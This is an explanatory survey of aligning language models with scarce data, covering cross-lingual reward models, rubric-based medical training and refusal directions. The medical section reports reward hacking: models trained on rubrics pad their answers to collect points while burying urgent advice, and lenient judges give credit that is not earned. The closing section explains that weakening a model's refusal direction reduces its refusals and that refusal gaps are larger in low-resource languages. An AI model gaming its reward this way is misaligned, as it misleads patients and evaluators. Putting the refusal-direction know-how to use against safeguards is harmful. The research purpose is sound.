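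When prompted with example answers, the Basque base model scored 4.39 out of 5 for safety and the instruction-tuned version scored 4.56, which is not a significant difference. The Finnish, Irish and Kakugo projects and the later merging study did not test safety. Devine and colleagues relied on GPT-OSS to refuse harmful requests and never asked it for harmful content. This makes harmful training examples less likely, but it also means that the smaller models were probably trained on very few refusals in their target languages.

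## Carrying preferences from English to other languages

A reward model trained on English preferences will score an answer in any language. If those scores were reliable, a team working in another language would not need its own preference labels. Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, show that the scores can be unreliable. They translated the request "Can you teach me to hotwire cars?", along with one safe and one unsafe answer, into Hindi and Bodo, a language of northeastern India. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it gave the safe answer −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45. That gap corresponds to a predicted chance of about 77% that a labeler would prefer the unsafe answer.

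The reward model did hardly better on a whole test set than on that one request. On pairs translated into Bodo from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safe and unsafe answers, it picked the better answer 54.3% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A team that used it to label 1,000 Bodo pairs for DPO would get about 457 of them backwards.

### Why transfer looked promising

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, an earlier study with encouraging results, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a model's answers in another. They tested summaries in six languages and conversation in three. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model in more than 70% of comparisons with the SFT-only version.

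Sometimes a reward model trained on a different language even worked better than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that every reward model has quirks, such as overrating certain words. A model that writes in the reward model's language can learn to exploit them, but one that writes in another language rarely uses those words.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared reward models trained on 86,000 English pairs with ones trained on machine translations of the same pairs. The English-trained models were 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points more accurate on average in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Part of the advantage may come from cleaner training text. Hong and colleagues also found that English training changed the base model's internal representations the least. On this account, the reward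 model learns what a good answer is like from the English pairs and gets its ability in other languages from the base model. Both studies used languages with plenty of text, so they couldn't show what happens when the base model has little ability in the language.

### Showing the reward model graded examples

Ghosal and colleagues propose Relic, a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and adds graded examples to its prompt, each pairing a good answer with a bad one. The examples are in related languages that the model handles better, such as Hindi and Bengali. Randomly chosen examples hardly helped, so the researchers trained a retriever, a small model that searches for useful ones.

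Training the retriever starts with a Bodo answer labelled good or bad. The retriever finds the 25 most similar good answers and the 25 most similar bad answers in, say, Hindi, which can form 625 good-bad pairs. The reward model scores the Bodo answer once with each pair in its prompt. The most useful pair is the one that produces the highest score if the Bodo answer is good, or the lowest if it is bad. The retriever learns to rank that pair first. After training, it supplies up to eight examples for each new answer.

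These are the accuracies for the four languages in the study, all of which it classes as low- or mid-resource:

| | Bodo | Santali | Manipuri | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, no examples | 54.3% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 62.5% |
| Safety, with Relic | 64.3% | 67.9% | 62.8% | 77.7% |
| General questions, no examples | 51.7% | 45.9% | 48.9% | 53.2% |
| General questions, with Relic | 57.9% | 60.3% | 62.5% | 65.9% |

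The gains are large, but the reward model still gets about a third of the safety pairs wrong in every language except Odia. The retriever also needs labelled answers in the target language, although single answers marked good or bad are easier to collect than pairs. Ghosal and colleagues did not train a language model with the improved scores, so the practical benefit is unknown.

### Ranking a model's own answers

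In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained language models with an English-trained reward model, and it mostly helped. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had a model write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. The reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred answer. The rejected answer was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average. If the scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, that is the answer closest to 4, even if another scored 1. Earlier work in English had found that training with such an answer works better than training with the worst one. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

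As with the Norwegian judge, a uniform bias does no harm when the answers being compared are all in one language. It would matter when Zhang and colleagues pooled the languages, because a pair could then contain answers in two languages. But the average scores of EuroLLM, the larger of their two models, differed between languages by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a typical spread of 6 within a language.

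They trained each model on one language at a time and on all seven together, which gives 14 results per model. After DPO, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM improved on standard benchmarks in 10 of the 14, usually by about a point, and the smaller Tiny Aya's scores changed by at most 0.6 points in either direction. SFT on translated answers lowered EuroLLM's scores by up to 9.9 points.

The gains were clearer in open-ended answers. A judge model chose EuroLLM's new answers over its old ones in 54% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the language, and Tiny Aya's in 56% to 66%. EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Welsh and Maltese, which has very little text online.

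No people evaluated these answers. The judge, Qwen3.6, belongs to the same family as Qwen3, the reward model's base, and this may have inflated the gains. A judge from another developer mostly found smaller gains and rated Tiny Aya slightly worse than before in Danish and English.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answers have to come from the model being trained, but their evidence is limited. When they trained EuroLLM on Tiny Aya's answers instead, it improved by 1.7 points in Danish but stayed flat or got slightly worse in several other languages. Across all languages, the average gain was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own answers and 0.2 with Tiny Aya's. Tiny Aya is also a weaker model, and the researchers sampled its answers with much less randomness, so those answers probably differed less from one another.

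A small Danish test in *CroCo* also gives some evidence against comparing fresh answers throughout training. Training on a fixed set of pairs raised EuroLLM's score by 0.6 points, while using fresh pairs left it almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that a model that keeps training against the same reward model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Why it helped in Maltese and failed in Bodo

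The difference most likely comes from how well each reward model's base model handles the language. The hotwiring test changed only the language and kept the reward model and answers the same. Across many requests, the scores separated safe answers from unsafe ones clearly in English, fairly well in Hindi, and hardly at all in Bodo. The reward model in *CroCo* has a newer multilingual base, and it picked the better answer 88.2% of the time on a test covering 23 languages. *CroCo* reports no such figure for Maltese or Welsh, so the only evidence that the reward model can judge answers in those languages is that training with it helped.

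In the Bodo case, the reward model was close to guessing on general questions as well as safety questions, so the difficulty is probably not specific to safety. When Hong and colleagues tested English-trained reward models, safety was their best category in all four languages, with accuracies between 82.6% and 89.3%.

The source of the answers may matter more. In the Relic test, the reward model has to rank two fixed answers translated from English. In *CroCo*, it can choose from 64 answers and only has to find one that is clearly better than another, so misjudging many of the answers in between does little harm. But this only works if the language model sometimes writes a good answer, which may not be true in Bodo. Neither study ran the newer reward model on the Bodo pairs, which is the obvious next step.

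### Three thousand translated pairs

Further evidence that the base model matters comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*. They had GPT-5 translate 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages, and trained on the English and translated versions together. Every prompt in the target language therefore had four answers, which they ranked in this order:

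good answer in the target language > good answer in English > bad answer in the target language > bad answer in English

Four answers give six comparisons. The loss is a weighted sum of the DPO losses for all six, plus an SFT term for the best answer. Each weight depends on how far apart the two answers should be and where the model currently ranks them. With this ranking, the model learns to answer in the user's language while also learning from the English pairs. However, the ranking puts a good English answer above a bad Swahili one, even though the English answer is little use to someone who can't read English.

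This table shows win rates against the same model after SFT alone. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary SFT and DPO on the same data, and the second is for the ranking method:

| Base model | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.3% → 63.0% | 38.6% → 44.1% | 34.9% → 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% → 62.9% | 28.0% → 50.8% | 24.6% → 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.0% → 68.5% | 46.2% → 61.8% | 34.8% → 53.9% |

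A number below 50% means that preference training made the model worse. Ordinary DPO had this effect in Swahili and Bengali with all three base models. The ranking method helped in every case, but only Llama 3 was clearly better than SFT alone in both languages. Lee and colleagues blame unstable training when the model has too little grounding in the language. A team in that position may do better to stop after SFT or spend its money on more raw text.

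The judge was GPT-5, which had also translated the training data, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own translations. Training on translated answers can also make a model sound foreign, as it did in Norwegian, and the study included no checks for this by native speakers.

### Learning how to learn from 100 pairs

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, assume that a team can collect 100 preference pairs in its own language. They use pairs from other languages to find a starting point from which the model can learn quickly:

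1. Pick a few languages with plenty of pairs, such as Spanish and Italian.
2. For each one, make a temporary copy of the model and give it a small amount of DPO training on a few pairs.
3. Measure the copy's loss on different pairs in the same language.
4. Adjust the original model to lower the copies' losses, then discard the copies.
5. After several hundred rounds, train the model with ordinary DPO on the 100 pairs in the target language.

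With one training step per copy, the procedure minimises the average, over the languages τ, of

L_τ( ω − α∇L_τ(ω) )

where ω stands for the model's weights, L_τ is the DPO loss in language τ, ∇L_τ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α is the size of the trial step. If α is 0, this is ordinary joint training on all the languages.

A made-up model with a single weight, w, shows the difference. Say the loss is ½w² in one language and 2(w − 10)² in another, and α is 0.2. Joint training settles on w = 8, and meta-learning on w = 2:

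| | Start at 8 | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss before the trial step | 40 | 130 |
| Total loss after one step in each language | 20.8 | 6.4 |

It makes sense to start closer to the language that is slower to learn, even though the start at 2 looks much worse at first. The second language's loss is steep, so a single step takes the model most of the way there.

Lin and colleagues prepared a tiny model, with 270 million parameters, on four Romance languages and then gave it 100 pairs in an unrelated or distantly related one. These are its win rates against the untrained model:

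| | Arabic | Indonesian | Kannada | Malayalam | Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on 100 pairs only | 53.7% | 49.0% | 59.3% | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Joint training first | 61.1% | 63.6% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 70.0% |
| Meta-learning first | 75.4% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 65.0% | 79.7% |

With a 7.1-billion-parameter model, meta-learning led joint training by only 1 to 5 points in French, Catalan and Romanian. The languages may explain this small lead better than the model's size does, because meta-learning led by less than one point in French and Catalan with the tiny model. On the larger model, joint training overtook meta-learning when there were 40,000 pairs in the target language.

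Reward models trained on the full preference data produced the scores, with no human judges. All of these languages have tens of thousands of preference pairs, most of which the researchers set aside to imitate scarcity. A language that is really short of pairs is usually short of raw text too, and the experiment didn't reproduce that.

### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Another way to stretch a few labels is to use them to label more data. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, start with 500 labelled pairs. They run each answer through a language model and record its activations, the numbers inside the model, at the answer's last word or word fragment. They then fit a linear probe, which turns those numbers, h, into a probability that the answer is a preferred one:

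p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w and b are the probe's learned parameters. In each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs, the answer with the higher p is labelled as preferred, and the pairs are then used for ordinary preference training.

The probe was right 58% to 62% of the time on a noisy dataset, where human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time. On a cleaner dataset, it was right 75% to 79% of the time. A model's activations can hold information that its verdicts lack. When the smallest model judged the cleaner dataset directly, it was right only 49.8% of the time, but a probe on the same model reached 75%.

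With DPO, training on the 50,000 probe labels beat training directly on the 500 human labels for four of five models. The probe labels were about as effective as 1,000 to 2,500 human labels. That is a useful reduction in human labeling, but the method needs tens of thousands of answer pairs to label, and someone would first have to produce those pairs in a small language.

These training experiments used established English datasets. The probes also worked in seven other widely spoken languages, with accuracies of 65% to 69%. For African languages, Galatolo and Beloucif tested only whether a probe could recognise positive and negative sentiment, which is much easier than judging advice.

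### Whose preferences are these?

A reward model could carry over the values of the people who labelled its English training data even if it made no errors in interpreting Bodo. Suppose someone asks whether to move an elderly father into a care home. English-speaking annotators might prefer an answer that stresses the father's independence, while many Bodo speakers might prefer one that stresses the family's duties. The pairs that Lee and colleagues translated come from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels were generated by AI rather than people.

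Accuracy on translated tests can't show whether speakers of other languages would prefer the same answers as English speakers. Researchers translated the answers but kept the original English labels, so a reward model scores well when it agrees with those labels. If Bodo speakers would have chosen differently, the test marks a model wrong for predicting their choice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge culture-specific answers differently in different languages.

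Hong and colleagues compared reward models trained on English preferences with models trained on Chinese translations of the same preferences. When tested in Chinese, the English-trained models were 17 to 27 points better at reasoning but 11 to 14 points worse at ordinary chat. Both sets of models learned from the same preferences, so Chinese annotators' values can't be the cause of these differences.

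PRISM, a 2024 collection of preferences from people in different parts of the world, provides more direct evidence. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped its conversations by the users' location and age. In base models, the average activations for preferred and rejected answers clearly differed. In the aligned versions, the difference was much smaller or absent, whereas on standard preference datasets alignment had made it larger. The researchers warn that a model aligned to one set of preferences may be a poor judge for people who hold another. This is a serious concern for any method that relies on an aligned judge, including the Norwegian one. But this evidence comes from the models' activations, and the study did not test whether their verdicts on PRISM got worse.

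They also tried to adapt models to people aged 18 to 24 in Africa, using 500 of the group's labels. In six of eight runs, the adapted model's answers were closer to the answers the group had preferred than were those of a model trained directly on all of the group's labels. Closeness was measured by text similarity, which is weak evidence of whether anyone in the group would like the answers better. "Africa" is also a very broad category for a study of cultural preferences.

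For coding or arithmetic, annotators' values hardly matter, so English preferences are a reasonable choice if the base model knows the language. For advice about family, health or religion, a team should first have local speakers compare about 200 pairs of answers and check how often the reward model agrees with them. This would reveal problems with the model's grasp of the language as well as differences in values. Random guessing would usually match 43% to 57% of the speakers' choices, so a result like Bodo's 54% would be no reason to trust the reward model.

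## Medicine: expert-written criteria as the training signal

Few medical specialists have time to write example answers. In 2022, a team at Google used only 40 example answers. In more recent projects, physicians or a model list what a good answer should contain, and the model being trained is rewarded when its answers match the list. This raises scores on medical tests, but it can also produce long answers in which the most urgent advice is hard to find.

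### Forty answers from five clinicians

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) started from Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model with 540 billion parameters. Five clinicians in the US and Britain wrote answers to common health questions and discarded any question they felt unable to answer well, which left 40 demonstrations.

Retraining such a large model would have been expensive, so the team trained a soft prompt instead. This is a short series of learned numbers that the model processes as if they were extra words in front of the instructions and the question. Training lowers the usual SFT loss,

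−log π(y | P, x)

but adjusts only the soft prompt, P, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Flan-PaLM with this soft prompt became Med-PaLM.

Nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 other questions without knowing where each answer came from, and five people without medical training rated helpfulness:

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
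| Left out important information | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Contained wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Were helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Forty demonstrations brought the model level with clinicians on scientific consensus and harm, although only one clinician rated each answer. The demonstrations did not reduce errors. The error rate rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, a difference of about four answers that may be due to chance, but the model's error rate was still too far above the clinicians' for chance to explain the gap. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt taught the model to write more detailed answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes. LIMA's thousand examples likewise seemed to teach style and format more than knowledge.

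The clinicians' filtering also removed questions that medicine can't yet answer, and those may be the ones where a model most needs an example to follow.

### How HealthBench adds up points

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses physicians' time differently. They write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation. The score for one conversation is

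(sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points available)

and the overall score is the average over conversations. A single conversation can score below zero.

Suppose a model tells the parent of the feverish two-year-old: "Give him plenty to drink and a dose of paracetamol that fits his weight. How high is his temperature? It should pass by tomorrow." An invented rubric might grade this answer as follows:

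| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to call a doctor at once, such as if the child is hard to wake | +10 | No | 0 |
| Says to dose fever medicine by weight | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Asks about the temperature or other symptoms | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises keeping the child drinking | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Predicts when the fever will end | −2 | Yes | −2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for small children | −8 | No | 0 |

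The answer earns 12 of 24 points, or 50%, even though it leaves out the most important advice. An answer that gave only the warning signs would score lower, with 10 points, or 42%.

The score also depends on the judge model's verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers met criteria. When several physicians checked the same answer against the same criterion, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75%. The judge's macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally, was 0.709, while guessing would score at most about 0.5.

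Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians were much more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although most of it remains unexplained.

Newer judges look better in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test. The best one reached an F1 of 0.851 against a final set of labels. Two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same labels, which drew on their own verdicts. The physicians reached only 0.756 against each other, but comparing the judge's score with that figure overstates the judge's reliability, because the final labels had already settled the physicians' disagreements. On a small set of English cases, judges scored about 0.67 and physicians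 0.73. A good judge model is probably about as reliable as one physician, or slightly less.

### Scores since GPT-4o

On the original HealthBench, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. By November 2026, the test no longer separated the leading models well, so *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares models on several medical tests, left it out.

*InclusionMed* uses a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at the test's launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built both the test and the top-scoring product. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the later GPT-5.6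 Sol scores 59.1 and Claude Opus 5 scores 57.8, both without extended reasoning.

The physicians' low score doesn't necessarily mean they gave worse advice. Rubrics mostly give points for what an answer includes, and physicians tend to be brief. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' reference answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model answers.

Performance also varies by task. Among the ten models that ranked highest in *InclusionMed*, the median score on HealthBench Professional was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculations. Their safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5.

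### From a test to a reward

A rubric that can grade a finished model can also grade each attempt during training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, training Qwen2.5 7B on about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. Qwen then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini graded them. As in the Norwegian project, reinforcement learning made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely.

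In one prompt, a man's blood is dangerously acidic, and the model has to work out how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. Most of the rubric's points require more than arithmetic. It gives 5 points for using the right formula, which yields 780 units, 5 for recommending only about 150 units at first, and 4 for explaining that correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

Gunjal and colleagues turned the verdicts into a reward in two ways. The first is a weighted average,

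r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known mistake. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

The single score worked better. On HealthBench, it beat training with a judge that had no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Using one fixed list of general criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt. As a compromise between the two, *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses the physicians' criteria for one type of HealthBench task into 29 that developers can reuse.

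A smaller experiment compared sources of expertise directly. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
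| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics worked as well as the physicians' when the model had a good answer to work from. Even without one, the best rubric writer, GPT-4o, produced a score of 34.2%. A team may therefore not need physicians to write the criteria for this purpose, but the best result still depended on having a good answer to every prompt, much as the Norwegian judge relied on English references.

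HealthBench probably understates how well SFT performs. It grades by rubric, which favours models trained on rubrics, and a model that imitates brief answers will lose points for coverage. GPT-4o mini also judged both training and evaluation in the main experiment, so the 31% may partly come from the model learning what that judge scores highly.

### What a physician's time buys

For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases to grade software that turns conversations with patients into medical notes. A rubric took them an average of 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50, while a model could write one for $0.02.

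The clinicians first picked the best and worst of several notes, then wrote criteria to explain the choice. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the judge model scored the best note above the worst in every combination of three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Any team could copy this check with little effort, and it catches criteria that sound sensible but don't capture what the expert preferred.

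There seem to be no comparable timings for physicians writing an answer or ranking two. The budget study estimates at most $1 for either, far less than a specialist would charge. A physician could probably write a 94-word answer in less than 17.7 minutes and compare two answers even faster, so rubrics are not cheap per prompt.

The advantage of expert-written rubrics is that they can be reused. A rubric can be used to rank 16 attempts at a prompt, which amounts to 120 pairwise comparisons, and then to rank new attempts as the model changes. Shah and colleagues used theirs on seven versions of the software without asking the clinicians to grade again.

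They also compared how rubrics from different sources ranked the same notes. In the later versions, agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and a model's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. A tau of 0.4 means that, leaving ties aside, two rubrics put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order. In the earlier versions, clinicians had agreed more with each other than with the model. Part of the change came from the notes, most of which by then scored close to 95%, leaving little to rank. Writing a faithful note is also a different task from giving advice, so the $0.02 rubric may do worse on advice.

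### Ten thousand characters about a fever

A model trained on a rubric may learn to collect points and neglect whatever the rubric leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained this way that answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physician-written criteria for the case. One of them required a clear referral that wasn't buried in the text.

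The experiment trained Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, for whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A judge model did the grading both times, so this is not a clinical result, but two judges given no rubric also preferred the original model.

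The reason is that advice about drinking, dosing and temperature is worth 14 points in the invented rubric and requires hardly any medical judgement, so a model can earn those points with every answer and still miss the warning signs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing answers to 300 cases before any training. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

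Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same reversal with a strong training judge. Three leading models compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

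In those rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for containing something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

The simplest of several possible remedies is to penalise length. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report*, HealthBench Professional deducts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 4,400 characters loses about 7 points. The penalty reduces the gain from padding, but it doesn't restore missing advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening answers by 42% did not change the score on the main decision.

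Changing how the points add up helped more. The researchers sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. If the warning signs, fluids and dosing formed one group, the invented answer would get no credit for its advice on fluids and dosing. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the main decision and 35.0 on the detailed criteria. Both scores are better than those from ordinary rubric training, but the main-decision score is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

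Plain SFT of the same model on the answers released with the rubrics did surprisingly well. It scored 35.1 on HealthBench, against 31.9 for ordinary rubric training, and scored higher than the untrained model on the main decision, but it lost 5.7 points on a medical licensing test. So where good answers already exist, imitating them may still be the safer choice.

More penalties could also help, but someone has to identify the mistakes to penalize. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the model-written criteria about mistakes made no difference to the HealthBench score, and they suspect that a model can't easily predict which mistakes matter. A team with access to a few hours of a physician's time might do best to have a model draft the positive criteria and the physician write the penalties.

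### Judges that give too much credit

A judge without enough expertise may also misapply a good rubric. In the fever case, it might count "see a doctor if you're worried" as meeting the criterion about warning signs. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges giving high marks when the required information or action is missing, and reports better results after adding explicit checks that it is present.

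Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this grows during training. They took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the stronger GPT-OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weaker judge also peaked on HealthBench after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward was still rising.

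Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or only addressed the right general topic. Splitting compound criteria can reduce the first kind of mistake. *RubricsTree* (2026) evaluates personal health assistants and found that replacing general principles with a tree of yes-or-no questions raised agreement with six experts from 0.291 to 0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rubrics also make a small judge more useful. When Gunjal and colleagues trained with judges of different sizes, scores ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and from 22.0% to 25.4% without.

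A team with no stronger judge to check against can still look for the point where training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers, o, with the rubric, C, in its prompt, and then measured how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric:

average of [ log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C) ], per token

The closer this measure is to zero, the more the model already answers as if it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving at about the same time as the scores from the three leading models. The measure can't detect a bad rubric.

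The choice of judge matters less for comparing finished models than these results suggest. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a study in which changing the judge moved pass rates by 9 to 22 points, but in *MedPsy* (2026), three judges of differing strictness ranked five models in the same order on HealthBench. The choice matters more in training, where a model has thousands of chances to find cases that its judge scores wrongly.

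### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

Rubrics are harder to write where experts disagree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three US-trained psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 0 means none and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the low agreement to principled differences over what response is appropriate and what an AI should do. That is plausible, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how much their own ratings would have varied if they had repeated them.

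Physicians often disagreed on HealthBench too, but Borgohain and Mariathas found no two specialties with reliably different rates of disagreement. HealthBench's physicians, however, were checking answers against criteria that other physicians had already agreed on, which is easier than deciding what the criteria should be.

If someone tells a chatbot that life feels pointless, one psychiatrist might want it to ask directly about suicide, and another might want it to give a crisis number without attempting an assessment. A rubric written by either psychiatrist would train the model to follow that psychiatrist's approach. A rubric that combined their criteria would give the most points to an answer that asked about suicide and gave the number, even though perhaps neither psychiatrist would want that.

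## Why models refuse less in low-resource languages: evidence from inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and still not refused. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the model has to learn more about the language only if it can't detect the harm. Otherwise, it may only need an adjustment. Studies of the activity inside open models suggest that in many languages the models detect harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. The findings conflict for languages with very little text, such as Yoruba.

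### Turning activations into a harm score

A language model processes a prompt in layers, often around 30 of them. Each layer produces its own activations, several thousand numbers for every token. To find where harm shows up in them, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the activations at the end of the prompt for each group, and subtract:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

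Dividing r by its length gives v, a direction of length 1 that points from the harmless average to the harmful one. A new prompt with activations h then gets the score

s = h · v

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (1, 2) for harmless prompts and (4, 6) for harmful ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average scores 2.2 and the harmful average 7.2. A new prompt with activations (3, 5) scores 5.8, which is closer to the harmful average.

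*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that weakening such a direction made models refuse less, and strengthening it made them refuse even harmless requests. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Steering a model along any of them still had much the same effect.

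Models also seem to have separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model along a harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless request as harmful, while pushing it along a refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing that judgement. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful requests may capture some of both, and researchers who use this method sometimes call the result a harmfulness direction and sometimes a refusal direction.

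### The English direction in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the same prompts into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each. The directions were roughly parallel, and changing a model's activations along the English one changed how often it refused in the other languages. Strengthening the English direction reduced the share of harmful Yoruba requests that Gemma 2 9B answered from 58% to 28%, and the model answered none in most other languages.

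If the refusal direction is shared across languages, refusal must fail for another reason. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts, whose activations lie closer together in other languages than in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* gives the same explanation for low-resource languages in particular.

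But separation can't be the whole explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups separate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The finding of parallel directions is also limited, because Wang and colleagues left out harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse when they computed each language's direction. The result therefore mostly describes cases where refusal already works.

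Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three languages with few digital resources and tested them on Qwen2.5 14B:

| | Harmful requests answered | With the English direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

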